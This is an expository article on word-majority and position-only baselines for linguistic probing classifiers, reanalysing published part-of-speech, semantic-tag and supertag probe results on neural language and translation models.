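# Single-token baselines for linguistic probes: how much of a probe's accuracy word identity or position explains

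## What a single-token baseline is and how to build one

A language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as each word's part of speech, from those vectors. Researchers use probes to find out what information the vectors contain. A probe's score is hard to interpret alone, because many linguistic properties are easy to guess without a model. Most English words are nearly always used as one part of speech, for example, so a lookup table from words to parts of speech does well. A single-token baseline is a table of this kind, whose only input is the identity of one word or its position in the sentence. Its accuracy shows how much of the probe's score a researcher could get just by counting how often each label occurs with each word or position.

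### Probes, vectors and parts of speech

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token receives a starting vector from a fixed list. Every layer of the model then computes a new vector for each token, drawing on the vectors of other tokens in the text. The starting vector is a static embedding, so "bank" has the same one in a sentence about rivers and in a sentence about loans. The vectors that the layers compute are contextual representations, because the surrounding words affect them. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the difference as one between word types and word instances. A word type is a distinct form, such as "run", and an instance is one occurrence of that form in a text. In a left-to-right model, a token's contextual representation depends on that token and the ones before it, while an encoder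 such as BERT uses the words on both sides.

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes f for the model and f_l(x) for the representation of input x at layer l. A probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. The model's weights stay frozen while g learns from labelled examples, and the researcher then reports g's accuracy on held-out examples. Belinkov imagines a result of 87.8 and points out that nobody can call it high or low without a comparison. The comparisons in his survey include always predicting the most common label, a probe on static embeddings, and a probe on a randomised copy of the network.

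Most of this work began with part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word of a sentence one label from a fixed set, such as noun, verb or determiner. The Universal Dependencies scheme has 17 labels. The older Penn Treebank scheme for English is finer, separating past-tense verbs from participles, for example. Context matters because words are ambiguous. "Back" can take six Penn tags, including adjective ("a back seat"), noun ("in the back") and verb ("to back the bill").

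Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, report that only 14% of the word types in a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text have more than one tag, but those types are common and make up 55% of the running text. Giving every word its most frequent tag is still right about 92% of the time on this corpus, because the tags of an ambiguous word are seldom equally likely. For example, "a" is occasionally the name of a letter but almost always a determiner. Human annotators and good taggers are right roughly 97% of the time. According to the textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2011), Charniak and colleagues showed in 1993 that such a "dumb" tagger reaches 90%, and later studies of taggers adopted it as their baseline. Probing research took the baseline from those studies.

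### The algorithm

The baseline needs the probe's training data, the probe's test data and no access to the model.

1. For each word type in the training data, count how often it occurs with each label.
2. Store the most frequent label of each type. Break ties at random or by a fixed rule.
3. Find the most frequent label in the whole training set, the global majority label.
4. Go through the test set. Predict the stored label for each word that has one, and the global majority label for each word that has none.
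5. Report the percentage of correct predictions on exactly the tokens that the probe's score covers.

*Reliable Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Corpora through Set-Valued Prediction* (2020) estimates P(t | w) as #(t, w) / #(w), the number of times word w carries tag t divided by the number of times w occurs. The baseline predicts the tag with the highest estimate. For a word outside the training data, it predicts the tag with the highest overall probability P(t).

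Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) call this procedure the local majority baseline in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, and Zhang and Bowman (2018) call it the word-conditional most frequent class in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*. It differs from the global majority baseline, which gives every token the same label.

Step 5 matters because a table scored on its own training data looks far too accurate. It is always right about words that occur only once in that data. A probe's margin over a baseline from another paper also isn't worth reporting if that paper used a different corpus or label set.

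### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens. "The" occurs 300 times, always as a determiner, and "dog" 400 times, always as a noun. "Run" occurs 200 times, 140 as a verb and 60 as a noun. The remaining 100 tokens are words that don't appear in the training data, and 55 of them are nouns. The training data contain the three known words in similar proportions, so the table maps "the" to determiner, "dog" to noun, "run" to verb, and any other word to noun.

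The table below gives the number of correct predictions for the two baselines and for two imaginary probes.

| Test tokens | Number | Global majority baseline | Single-token baseline | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| "dog" | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| "run" | 200 | 60 | 140 | 195 | 150 |
| unseen words | 100 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 515 | 895 | 950 | 950 |

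The single-token baseline scores 89.5% and both probes score 95%. The headroom is the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, here 10.5 points, and the probes gain 5.5 of those points. The share of headroom is therefore

(95 − 89.5) / (100 − 89.5) = 5.5 / 10.5 ≈ 52%.

Measured from the global majority baseline of 51.5%, the same probes would close 43.5 of the 48.5 points to perfect accuracy, or about 90%, but most of that gain comes from word identity.

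The probes differ much more than their totals show. The words "the" and "dog" each determine their own label, so a correct answer on them is no evidence that the vectors encode context. Only "run" takes two labels in this example, and telling them apart requires the rest of the sentence. The baseline always answers "verb" for "run" and is right on 70% of its occurrences. Probe A is right on 97.5% and Probe B on 75%, barely better than the baseline. A probe with 950 correct answers can get at most 800 of them from the other words, so at least 150 must be on "run". A total of 95% is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 75% to 100% on "run". *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* makes a related criticism of how taggers are evaluated in general: per-token accuracy gives credit for every punctuation mark and other unambiguous token.

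A researcher can pool the thousands of words like "run" in real corpora. Words whose second label is reasonably frequent are better choices, because a word like "a", which is formally ambiguous but almost always a determiner, is little more informative than "dog".

### Words that the training data lack

Probe B's whole advantage over Probe A comes from unseen words, and it may not depend on context at all. These words are missing from the probe's training data, but they appear many times in the language model's much larger training text. Even if "cat" is missing from the probe's examples, its static embedding lies near that of "dog", so a probe that has learned to label that region "noun" will label "cat" correctly in any sentence. The lookup table doesn't represent similarity between words, so it understates how much accuracy word identity alone can provide.

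A probe on static embeddings closes this gap and is useful alongside the table. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained part-of-speech probes on Llama-3-8B, using an English corpus of about 250,000 tokens with the 17 Universal Dependencies labels. The probe on the static layer-0 embeddings was 0.88 accurate, compared with 0.92 for the probe on layer 30, close to the model's output. The layer-30 probe, which could also use context, therefore made about a third fewer errors.

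Studies differ in which label they assign to words missing from the table. Dalvi and colleagues use the global majority label, as in step 4 above. Zhang and Bowman instead fix a vocabulary of 50,000 words and replace every other word with one placeholder in both the training and test data, so the placeholder has its own label counts. In principle, this gives a better guess, because rare words resemble other rare words more than they resemble the corpus as a whole, which is full of determiners and prepositions.

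The baseline can also use a dictionary. For Bulgarian, *Feature-Rich Part-of-speech Tagging for Morphologically Complex Languages* (2019) combines the table with a lexicon that lists each word's possible tags. If a word is missing from the training data, the baseline looks up its possible tags and predicts the one that is most frequent in training among words with the same set. This gives 94.40% accuracy, which the paper calls over-optimistic because the lexicon happens to contain every word type in the test set.

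Spelling also helps with unseen words. In *Unsupervised Learning of Word-Category Guessing Rules*, 347 of the 5,970 words in a text, nearly 6%, were missing from the tagger's lexicon. The tagger was right on 81.8% of them with its original guessing component and on 90.5% with a better set of rules. When the researcher added the words to the lexicon, accuracy on them rose to 98.5%. Full taggers also use context, so these figures are not baselines for a probe, but they give an idea of how much the treatment of unseen words can change a score. It is sensible to report the percentage of unknown tokens and separate accuracies for known and unknown ones, as *TnT* does for a statistical tagger.

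### The ceiling for word identity

There is a limit to what any predictor can achieve if its only input is the word type. Let p(v) be the probability that a token is of type v, and p(y | v) the probability that a token of type v has label y. A predictor of this kind must give the same label to every occurrence of v. If it chooses label y, it is right on a fraction p(y | v) of those occurrences, and the best choice is the label for which that fraction is largest. Summing over the vocabulary gives the ceiling:

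C = Σ_v p(v) · max_y p(y | v)

A predictor that sees only the current word cannot exceed C in the long run, even if it knows the most frequent label of every word in the language. In the worked example, treating the test proportions as true probabilities, the three known words contribute 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. The unseen words contribute at most 0.10, which they do if each has only one possible label. The ceiling is then 94%, well above the baseline's 89.5%. The two probes at 95% are one point above this ceiling. They close about half the gap between the baseline and 100%, but only one sixth of the gap between the ceiling and 100%.

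A baseline built from finite training data falls below C for two reasons. Some test words are missing from the table, as above, and others are so rare in training that their most common label there is the wrong one. Suppose "run" is a noun 30% of the time and occurs only three times in training. Nouns will outnumber verbs in those three examples about 22% of the time, and the table will then label every test occurrence of "run" as a noun. Averaged over possible training sets, accuracy on "run" drops from 70% to about 61%.

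How much a small training set lowers the baseline's accuracy depends on the labels. For parts of speech, the loss comes mostly from words missing from the training set. The learning curves in *TnT*, on German newspaper text, show high accuracy on known words even with very small training corpora. Finer labels need more data. Zhang and Bowman computed the baseline for supertagging, in which each word receives one of 1,327 detailed labels for its syntactic role. The baseline scored 62.3% with 1% of the training sentences, 68.3% with 10%, and 71.6% with all of them. A probe's margin over the baseline can therefore grow or shrink with the size of the training set, and a small set makes a probe look better than it should if its vectors already group similar words together.

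The label probabilities p(y | v) also appear in a recent theory of why linear probes work. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, gives the example of "Qatar", a token type that is strongly associated with the label "location" although its exact reading depends on context. A single-token baseline uses only the target word, whereas the probe in Wang's theory uses a vector built from the surrounding words without the target word. Wang compares this probe with the best possible rule for the same input and splits the excess error into a part that comes from the model's pre-training and a part due to the finite number of labelled examples. A lookup table has only the second kind of error, because it uses the word itself rather than a learned representation.

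### What "the baseline explains the accuracy" can mean

The simplest way to calculate how much of a probe's accuracy word identity explains is to divide the baseline's accuracy by the probe's. In the example, 89.5 / 95 is 94%. This ratio is a poor measure because it counts correct predictions that any guesser would make, so it is nearly always large. By the same measure, the global majority baseline, which always predicts "noun", explains 54% of the probe's accuracy. On a task with two equally common labels, coin flips would explain 53% of the accuracy of a probe that scores 95%.

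The share of headroom leaves those successes out. It is the net proportion of the baseline's errors that the probe removes, which is 52% in the example. It is zero when the probe equals the baseline and negative when the probe does worse. Its weakness is that it assumes 100% accuracy is achievable. For the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, where the baseline is near 92% and human annotators are near 97%, a probe as good as a human would close only five of the eight points. The measure also becomes unstable when the baseline is very high. At a baseline of 98%, half a point of accuracy is a quarter of the headroom, and a difference that small may be noise.

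Another measure is the probe's accuracy on the items that the baseline gets wrong. In the example, these are the 60 noun uses of "run" and the 45 unseen words that are not nouns, 105 in all. Let c be the number of these that the probe labels correctly, and e the number of items that the baseline labels correctly and the probe does not. The probe's accuracy on the baseline's errors is c / 105, while its share of headroom is (c − e) / 105. A probe with 950 correct answers has c − e = 55, so its share of headroom is 52%. Its accuracy on the baseline's errors is also 52% if e = 0, but it is 71% if e = 20 (c = 75) and 100% if e = 50 (c = 105). The share of headroom is thus a lower bound on accuracy over the baseline's errors, and can be well below it.

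This last measure comes closest to what most people want to know, which is whether the vectors carry information that the word does not. But it can mislead, because the baseline's errors on known words are minority uses by construction. A probe that called every "run" a noun would be right on all 60 of these errors and wrong on the 140 verbs. Checking accuracy on both uses of "run" guards against that. The calculation also requires the probe's and the baseline's predictions for each item, whereas two published totals are enough for the ratio and the share of headroom.

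On any of these measures, a high baseline shows that word identity would be enough to label most items correctly, but not that the probe relies on it. A first check is whether a token's identity can be recovered from the model's representations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a check, which trains a separate linear probe for each layer of a frozen model to recover the token's ID from its vector. Where that succeeds, a part-of-speech probe on the same layer could be working as a lookup table from words to tags. Researchers have also tested the probe itself by giving each word type a random label and measuring how well the probe memorises these labels.

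### One word, any word, or only the position

The baseline described so far uses the target word, whose label the probe predicts, and suits properties of individual words. When the label describes an unfinished text, the natural choice is the last word before the break, because a left-to-right model's vector has the most context there. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe for the abstract rule behind a prompt and, as a similar control, another for the identity of the last visible token.

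Other properties belong to a whole sentence, such as its tense or the relation it expresses between two people or places, and the most informative word can be anywhere in the sentence. The baseline for these properties counts, for each word type, how often sentences that contain it have each label. For a test sentence, it picks the word with the most lopsided label counts and predicts that word's majority label. For example, "yesterday" would predict past tense and "tomorrow" would predict future. The baseline must exclude words below some minimum count, say 20 sentences, because a word that occurs only once always has completely lopsided counts. A classifier that combines evidence from all the words is stronger, but it is not a single-token baseline. For relations, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) scores how characteristic each token is of one relation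 compared with the others in the same test episode. When its probe is correct, the tokens that contribute most to the prediction are often relation words such as "crosses".

The position-only version replaces the word type with a position in the sentence, counted from the start or the end. The algorithm and the ceiling formula are the same, with position i in place of type v. English sentences usually end in a punctuation mark and often begin with a pronoun or a determiner, so even this table beats the global majority baseline on parts of speech. Position was a confound in a study by Bondielli and colleagues. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses each vector as a small number of active units, and looked for units that respond to particular parts of speech. Many of their test sentences followed patterns like "I see the dog", in which the first word is always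 a pronoun. Some units were responding to the first position. When the researchers put a word of another class there, the activity moved to that word.

### Words and token IDs

Everything in the word-level table comes from the annotated corpus. Two laboratories that use the same corpus, training and test split, and capitalization rules will therefore get the same baseline, whichever model they study, and can use it as a fixed reference for comparing models. One exception is when the researcher restricts the table's vocabulary to match the model's, as Zhang and Bowman did, because the baseline then depends on the model.

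The accuracy of a table keyed on token IDs also depends on how the model's tokenizer splits text. BERT's English vocabulary has 30,000 entries, while the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa has 250,000 for a hundred languages. Suppose a test set contains "walker" 50 times as a noun and "walked" 50 times as a verb. If the tokenizer keeps both words whole, the table is right every time. If it splits them into "walk" and an ending, and the table uses the first piece, both words share one entry and the table is right half the time. Using the last piece would fix this, and would also help with unseen words, since a new word ending in "-ed" is probably a verb.

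The corpus labels whole words, but the tokenizer splits some words into pieces, so the experimenter must choose which piece represents the word. Bondielli and colleagues chose the leftmost. In a left-to-right model such as Llama-3-8B, the vector of the leftmost piece cannot depend on the pieces after it, so the probe lacks the ending of a split word. A baseline that uses a whole-word table includes the ending, which gives it better information than the probe on those words and makes the probe's margin over it too small.

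A token-ID table is the right comparison for some purposes, since it matches what the model receives as input. But margins over it can't be compared between models with different tokenizers. Suppose probes on two models both score 95%. The first model's tokenizer keeps words whole, and its token-ID baseline is 89.5%. The second's splits many words, and its baseline is 80%. The first probe covers 52% of the headroom above its baseline and the second covers 75%, though the two are equally accurate on the same words.

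## The word-majority baseline in linguistic correlation analysis

In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues compared their probes on whole networks with the single-token baseline, so their results show how much those probes improved on a simple word count. They were looking for individual neurons that carry linguistic information. A neuron here is one dimension of a word's vector, a number that changes from word to word. Their method, linguistic correlation analysis, trains a probe on all of a network's neurons and then ranks the neurons by their weights in the probe.

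### From a probe to a ranking of neurons

The researchers studied translation models and language models built with LSTMs, an older architecture that processes a sentence one word at a time. The language models processed text from left to right. From the translation models, the researchers used only the encoder, which processes the source sentence in both directions. The French and English text came from United Nations documents, and the German text came from a translation competition.

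For parts of speech and morphology, they trained each probe on 20,000 sentences and tested it on 4,000, using labels from automatic taggers. The morphological labels are finer than parts of speech and include features such as person and number. For English they also used semantic tags, which sort words by meaning into classes such as location or month of the year.

The probe is a logistic regression, with one weight for every pair of neuron and label. To score a label, it multiplies each neuron's value by the matching weight and adds up the results, and it then converts the scores of all the labels into probabilities. Training minimises

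L(θ) = −Σ_i log P(l_i | x_i) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

where l_i is the correct label of word x_i and θ stands for the weights. The first term is large when the probe gives correct labels a low probability. The second is the sum of the absolute weights, and it pushes many of them to zero, so that a few neurons do most of the work. Used alone, it tends to keep one neuron from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. The third term, the sum of the squared weights, counteracts this by spreading weight across the group. The combination is known as elastic-net regularisation.

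Dalvi and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001. In their search over values for English parts of speech, accuracy was 94.0% with no penalty and 93.4% at this setting. With λ₁ ten times larger, it was 90.9%, below the word-majority baseline of 91.6%, so the choice of penalty can determine whether a probe beats the baseline.

For each label, the algorithm sorts the neurons by absolute weight and picks the top ones that together hold some small percentage of the total. The picks for all labels go at the head of the ranking. The algorithm then gradually raises the percentage and appends any new neurons. Suppose neurons A, B and C have weights 6, 3 and 1 for "noun" and 1, 2 and −7 for "verb". At 50%, A is enough for "noun" and C for "verb", so these two come first. B enters only when the percentage passes 60, because A alone no longer covers "noun". C's negative sign doesn't matter, since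 reliable evidence against a label is as useful to the probe as evidence for it.

### The probes and the baseline

The table gives the accuracies in percent, along with the share of headroom that each probe closes.

| Task | Baseline | Translation model | Language model | Share of headroom, translation model | Share of headroom, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 6% | −6% |
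| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.1 | −14% | 6% |
| English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 23% | 15% |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 | 37% | 11% |
| German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 40% | 28% |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 22% | 17% |

The probes beat the baseline in ten of twelve cases, but they always close less than half of the headroom. The paper's text mentions only one of the two exceptions, the language model on French parts of speech. The figures show a larger one on French morphology, where the translation model's probe is 1.5 points below the baseline.

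Raw accuracy doesn't show most of this variation. The translation model's probes score 93.2, 93.5 and 93.6 on French, English and German parts of speech, but the German probe removes 40% of the baseline's errors and the French probe only 6%. This difference may not be due to the languages, because the German text comes from a different source, and the repetitive wording of United Nations documents may make their words easier for the baseline to label.

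Some of the headroom may also be unattainable. Automatic taggers produced the labels for every task except semantic tagging, so a probe that analysed a sentence correctly would be marked wrong wherever the tagger had made a mistake.

A score below the baseline doesn't prove that the vectors lack information about context. The baseline is a lookup table that stores every training word exactly, while a linear probe must classify thousands of word types with a single set of regularized weights. The probe could handle ambiguous words well and still do worse than the baseline because of errors on rare ones. Likewise, a margin over the baseline could come entirely from words not seen in training. The paper reports only overall scores, which aren't enough to rule out either possibility.

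The translation model has the larger margin on five of the six tasks. This may be only weak evidence about translation as a training goal, because the translation model's encoder uses the words on both sides of the target, while the language model uses only those on the left.

### Probes on the selected neurons

Dalvi and colleagues tested their ranking in two ways. In the masking test, they kept the trained probe unchanged and set all but the chosen neurons to zero. The probe for English parts of speech labeled 69.8% of words correctly with the top 10% of the translation model's neurons (about 200 of 2,000) and 15.8% with the bottom 10%, so the ranking clearly picks out the neurons that this probe depends on.

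In the other test, they trained a new probe on only the chosen neurons to measure how much information those neurons hold. The paper gives these scores without the baseline, so the table below repeats the baseline from the earlier comparison. The figures are percentages for the translation model.

| Task | Baseline | All neurons | Top 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 81.8 |
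| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 73.5 | 80.6 | 75.1 |
| English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 80.8 |
| German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 |

The top neurons recover most of the full probe's accuracy, as the researchers point out, but on four of the six tasks a probe on the top 20% still does worse than the baseline. For English parts of speech, the scores of 89.1 and 91.2 are both below the baseline's 91.6, and the probe passes the baseline only when it has more of the lower-ranked neurons. In the language model, the top 20% beat the baseline only on German parts of speech, by 90.4 to 89.3.

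If a linguistic neuron is one that reflects a word's role in its particular sentence, the selected neurons' accuracies on English parts of speech are no evidence that they are linguistic. Giving each word its most frequent label is more accurate, and it ignores the sentence entirely. The evidence is stronger for German parts of speech and English semantic tags, where 10% of the neurons are enough to beat this baseline, though unseen words could account for some of the margin.

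But "linguistic" can also mean that a neuron groups words by a grammatical property, wherever the network gets the information. A neuron whose activation is high for nouns and low for verbs would count, even if its activation for a given word is the same in every sentence. The baseline shows only that high accuracy isn't enough to distinguish these neurons from ones that track context, so it isn't an argument against calling them linguistic in this sense.

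The ranking does not show what the network itself relies on, either. Dalvi and colleagues also removed neurons from the translation model and measured the quality of its output with BLEU, a standard score for translation. For comparison, they used a second ranking that needs no labels and ranks neurons higher when they have close counterparts in separately trained models. Removing the top 50 neurons in that ranking lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with half a point for the bottom 50. Removing neurons in the order of the part-of-speech ranking did less damage than starting from the top of the label-free ranking, but more than starting from the bottom.

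### Months, negations and numbers

Dalvi and colleagues also listed the ten words that most activate a given neuron. In the English–French model, the list for neuron 1925 contains nine month names and "presidential". The list for neuron 1960 contains "no", "not", "nothing", "neither" and similar words, along with "whether" and "appeal". All ten words for neuron 1590 are two-digit numbers.

The lists make the neurons easy to name, but a lookup table could produce the same lists. "August" nearly always refers to the month in United Nations documents, so a neuron can detect months by responding to a dozen word types. "May" would be a better test, because a capitalised "May" can also be a verb that opens a sentence. However, a list of words without their sentences cannot show whether the neuron separates the two uses.

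*Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023) gives similar lists for later models. One neuron in the transformer XLNet, which the paper associates with third-person verbs, responds most to "achieves", "drops", "installments", "steps", "lapses" and "refunds". "Installments" is a noun, and several of the others can be nouns, so the neuron may be responding to the final "s".

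This also bears on a main finding of the 2018 study, that some properties are concentrated in a few neurons while others are spread over many. Dalvi and colleagues counted the top neurons that hold 25% of a label's weight. Months needed a couple of neurons and German postpositions fewer than ten, while nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen. They describe this as a difference between closed classes, which rarely gain new words, and open classes. A simpler reading is that a probe needs fewer neurons to recognise twelve words than to recognise thousands, regardless of what the network encodes about grammar.

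In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, an overlapping group of researchers (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) measured this more directly. They calculated how much of a neuron's variation the word's identity explains, and how much its position in the sentence explains. This applies the idea of the single-token baseline to a neuron instead of a probe. In an English–Spanish model, word identity explains 94% of the variation in neuron 260 and position explains less than 1%. For neuron 464, the figures are 10% and 92%. The identity figures are probably somewhat too high because the researchers computed them on the test set, much as a lookup table's accuracy is inflated when measured on its own training data.

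Several of the ten neurons at the top of one ranking fit neither description. For example, word identity explains 30% of neuron 221, and position explains 1%. This appears to be the same neuron that predicts, with 79% accuracy, whether a word begins, continues or is outside a noun phrase. That property depends on the neighbouring words, so neuron 221 is more likely to reflect the sentence than the month neuron is.

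In an English–Arabic model, Bau and colleagues found a neuron that tends to be positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held", although it is also weakly positive for nouns like "videos". They also changed neurons and looked at the effect on translations. Altering the most predictive tense neuron in an English–Spanish model changed the verb from past to present in 67% of cases and from present to past in 49%. Changing five neurons at once succeeded in at most 37% of cases for number and 21% for gender. The tense result is good evidence that the model uses the neuron as a marker of tense. An English verb form often shows its tense without any context, so a neuron here could depend largely on the word and still serve a grammatical function.

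### Four pre-trained models

Two years later, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues applied the method to larger models in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They studied ELMo, which is a recurrent network like the LSTMs above, and the transformers BERT, XLNet and Transformer-ELMo. They joined each word's vectors from all layers into one vector, which gave 9,984 neurons for BERT and XLNet, 7,168 for Transformer-ELMo and 3,072 for ELMo.

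They replaced the manual choice of λ₁ and λ₂ with an automatic search. The search favours settings that widen the gap between the top and bottom neurons in the masking test and penalises any loss of accuracy from regularisation. They then retrained the probe on the top 1% of neurons, the top 2% and so on, until its accuracy was within about half a point of the full probe's.

They also reported selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task where each word type has a random label. The table gives accuracy in percent and selectivity in points, first with all neurons and then with the selected ones.

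| Task | Model | Selected neurons | Accuracy, all / selected | Selectivity, all / selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | BERT | 400 | 96.04 / 95.86 | 14.45 / 31.68 |
| | XLNet | 400 | 96.13 / 96.49 | 23.49 / 31.82 |
| | Transformer-ELMo | 430 | 96.39 / 96.07 | 22.65 / 37.31 |
| | ELMo | 368 | 96.48 / 96.22 | 19.82 / 38.51 |
| Semantic tags | BERT | 400 | 92.09 / 92.12 | 5.77 / 27.17 |
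| | XLNet | 400 | 92.64 / 92.62 | 14.03 / 26.55 |
| | Transformer-ELMo | 716 | 91.94 / 91.97 | 12.78 / 23.87 |
| | ELMo | 307 | 93.29 / 93.17 | 11.18 / 32.28 |
| Supertagging | BERT | 1,500 | 92.16 / 92.36 | 7.33 / 15.06 |
| | XLNet | 1,500 | 92.55 / 92.39 | 14.02 / 24.15 |
| | Transformer-ELMo | 2,365 | 91.70 / 91.39 | 11.99 / 18.32 |
| | ELMo | 1,014 | 91.19 / 90.95 | 11.48 / 17.88 |

A fourth task, dividing sentences into phrases, gave similar results. BERT needed 1,000 neurons for it and scored 94.99% with them, compared with 95.01% with all its neurons.

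Neither the paper nor its appendix contains a word-majority baseline, although the 2018 study had one. Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much BERT improves on such a baseline. The part-of-speech data come from the Penn Treebank, and on *Wall Street Journal* text from that corpus the baseline is right about 92% of the time. BERT's 96.04% would therefore close about half of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. For supertagging, Zhang and Bowman's baseline was 71.6% with a slightly larger label set, so BERT's 92.16% would close roughly 70% of the gap. Both estimates are approximate because the data differ, but supertagging probably gives stronger evidence that BERT's representations encode context, even though its accuracy is lower.

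The two tasks rank in the opposite order on selectivity. With the selected neurons, BERT's probe has a selectivity of 31.68 on parts of speech and 15.06 on supertagging. The two measures can rank tasks differently because selectivity depends heavily on how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and the supertagging probe can use almost four times as many neurons to do so.

The same effect makes the rise in selectivity from 14.45 to 31.68 on parts of speech harder to interpret. Durrani and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the probe on selected neurons memorises less and that the selection works. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the score on the random labels, which falls from 81.59% with all neurons to 64.18% with 400. A probe with 4% of the inputs has far fewer weights for storing word-label pairs, so this score would probably fall in a similar way with any 400 neurons.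 A fair test of the ranking would compare the selected neurons with 400 random ones, but the paper has no selectivity figures for a random set.

The fall shows that the smaller probe isn't simply memorising an arbitrary label for each word, because it still labels parts of speech with 95.86% accuracy. It must be using features that many words in the same class share. Those features could still belong to the word types themselves, as they do in static embeddings, so selectivity cannot replace the missing baseline.

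### How much the ranking adds

In 2023, Durrani and colleagues retrained probes on random neurons but again reported only their accuracy. Using 5% of BERT's neurons, probes scored 95.92% on parts of speech with the top-ranked set, 94.12% with a random set and 93.20% with the bottom-ranked set. For English in multilingual BERT, the three scores were 94.60%, 94.55% and 94.48%, so the ranking made almost no difference. They conclude that these networks store the same information many times over. If so, the set with the highest weights is one of many that would work, and its high accuracy is no reason to single out its members as the part-of-speech neurons.

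In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object that the usual evaluation confuses the quality of a neuron ranking with the quality of the probe. They tested two kinds of probe with seven rankings, including random and reversed ones, on 156 combinations of language, property and layer of multilingual BERT. In about half of these, one probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the other with its supposedly best ranking. This happened in most of the part-of-speech cases, where a Gaussian probe beat a linear one. The Gaussian probe had lower selectivity, and Antverg and Belinkov attribute its lead to memorisation, which works well on parts of speech because many tokens are function words such as pronouns and determiners.

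Ranking neurons helps more when the probe gets very few of them. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared several ranking methods on BERT, averaging over parts of speech and layers. With 30 neurons, random choice gave an accuracy of 0.81 and the ranking methods 0.91 to 0.95. With 100, random choice reached 0.92 and the ranking methods 0.95 to 0.98. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in recent models for probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Small random subsets do fairly well, and the advantage of selected neurons grows as the subsets shrink. Probes still work well with only 0.01% of the neurons, about ten, if those neurons are selected.

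## Trained and untrained networks against the most frequent tag

The probes of Dalvi and colleagues usually beat the most frequent tag. Grammar learned in training could explain this margin, but so could traces of the neighbouring words in the network's vectors, because a recurrent network mixes the words of a sentence together even with random weights. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman separated the two explanations by also probing untrained encoders, which have the same architecture as trained ones but keep their random starting weights.

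### Four training tasks and none

They trained LSTMs on four tasks. The language models predict the next word, the translation models turn English into German, the skip-thought models produce the sentence that follows the one they read, and the autoencoders reproduce their input. All the training text came from one machine translation competition, in sets of 1 to 63 million sentences (at most 5 million for translation). Most encoders process a sentence in both directions. The main language model joins the vectors of two separately trained models, one left to right and the other right to left.

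The probe has a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so it can learn combinations of features that a linear probe cannot. It predicts either one of 45 part-of-speech tags or one of 1,327 supertags on *Wall Street Journal* text. For instance, a verb's supertag records whether the verb takes an object, so it depends heavily on the rest of the sentence. The researchers trained each probe on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences.

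Accuracies are in percent. The untrained column shows first-layer accuracy for two encoders with different random weights, and the language model column shows accuracy for the best layer of the model trained on 63 million sentences. The untrained encoders' share of headroom is based on their average accuracy.

| Task | Probe's training data | Single-token baseline | Untrained encoders | Language model | Share of headroom, untrained | Share of headroom, language model |
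|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5, 74.5 | 94.8 | −40% | 71% |
| | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5, 90.6 | 96.1 | 17% | 66% |
| | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7, 93.8 | 96.9 | 38% | 69% |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9, 62.0 | 83.9 | −2% | 57% |
| | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0, 77.0 | 90.1 | 27% | 69% |
| | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4, 85.3 | 93.1 | 48% | 76% |

With all the labelled data, the untrained encoders, whose weights are random, achieve 55% of the language model's margin over the baseline on parts of speech and 64% on supertags. They also beat several trained networks. The autoencoders score at most 93.1% on parts of speech and 84.5% on supertags, and the skip-thought models trained on a million sentences score 90.8% and 84.4%. On supertags, the untrained encoders also slightly outperform a left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences, which scores 84.9%. The encoders have access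 to the words on both sides of the target, which helps slightly more on this task than all of that model's training.

These results weaken the evidence from the 2018 neuron study, in which probes on English parts of speech closed 23% of the headroom for the translation model and 15% for the language model. Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoders closed 38%. The corpora and probes differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but closing 15% or 23% of the headroom can't on its own establish that a network learned any grammar.

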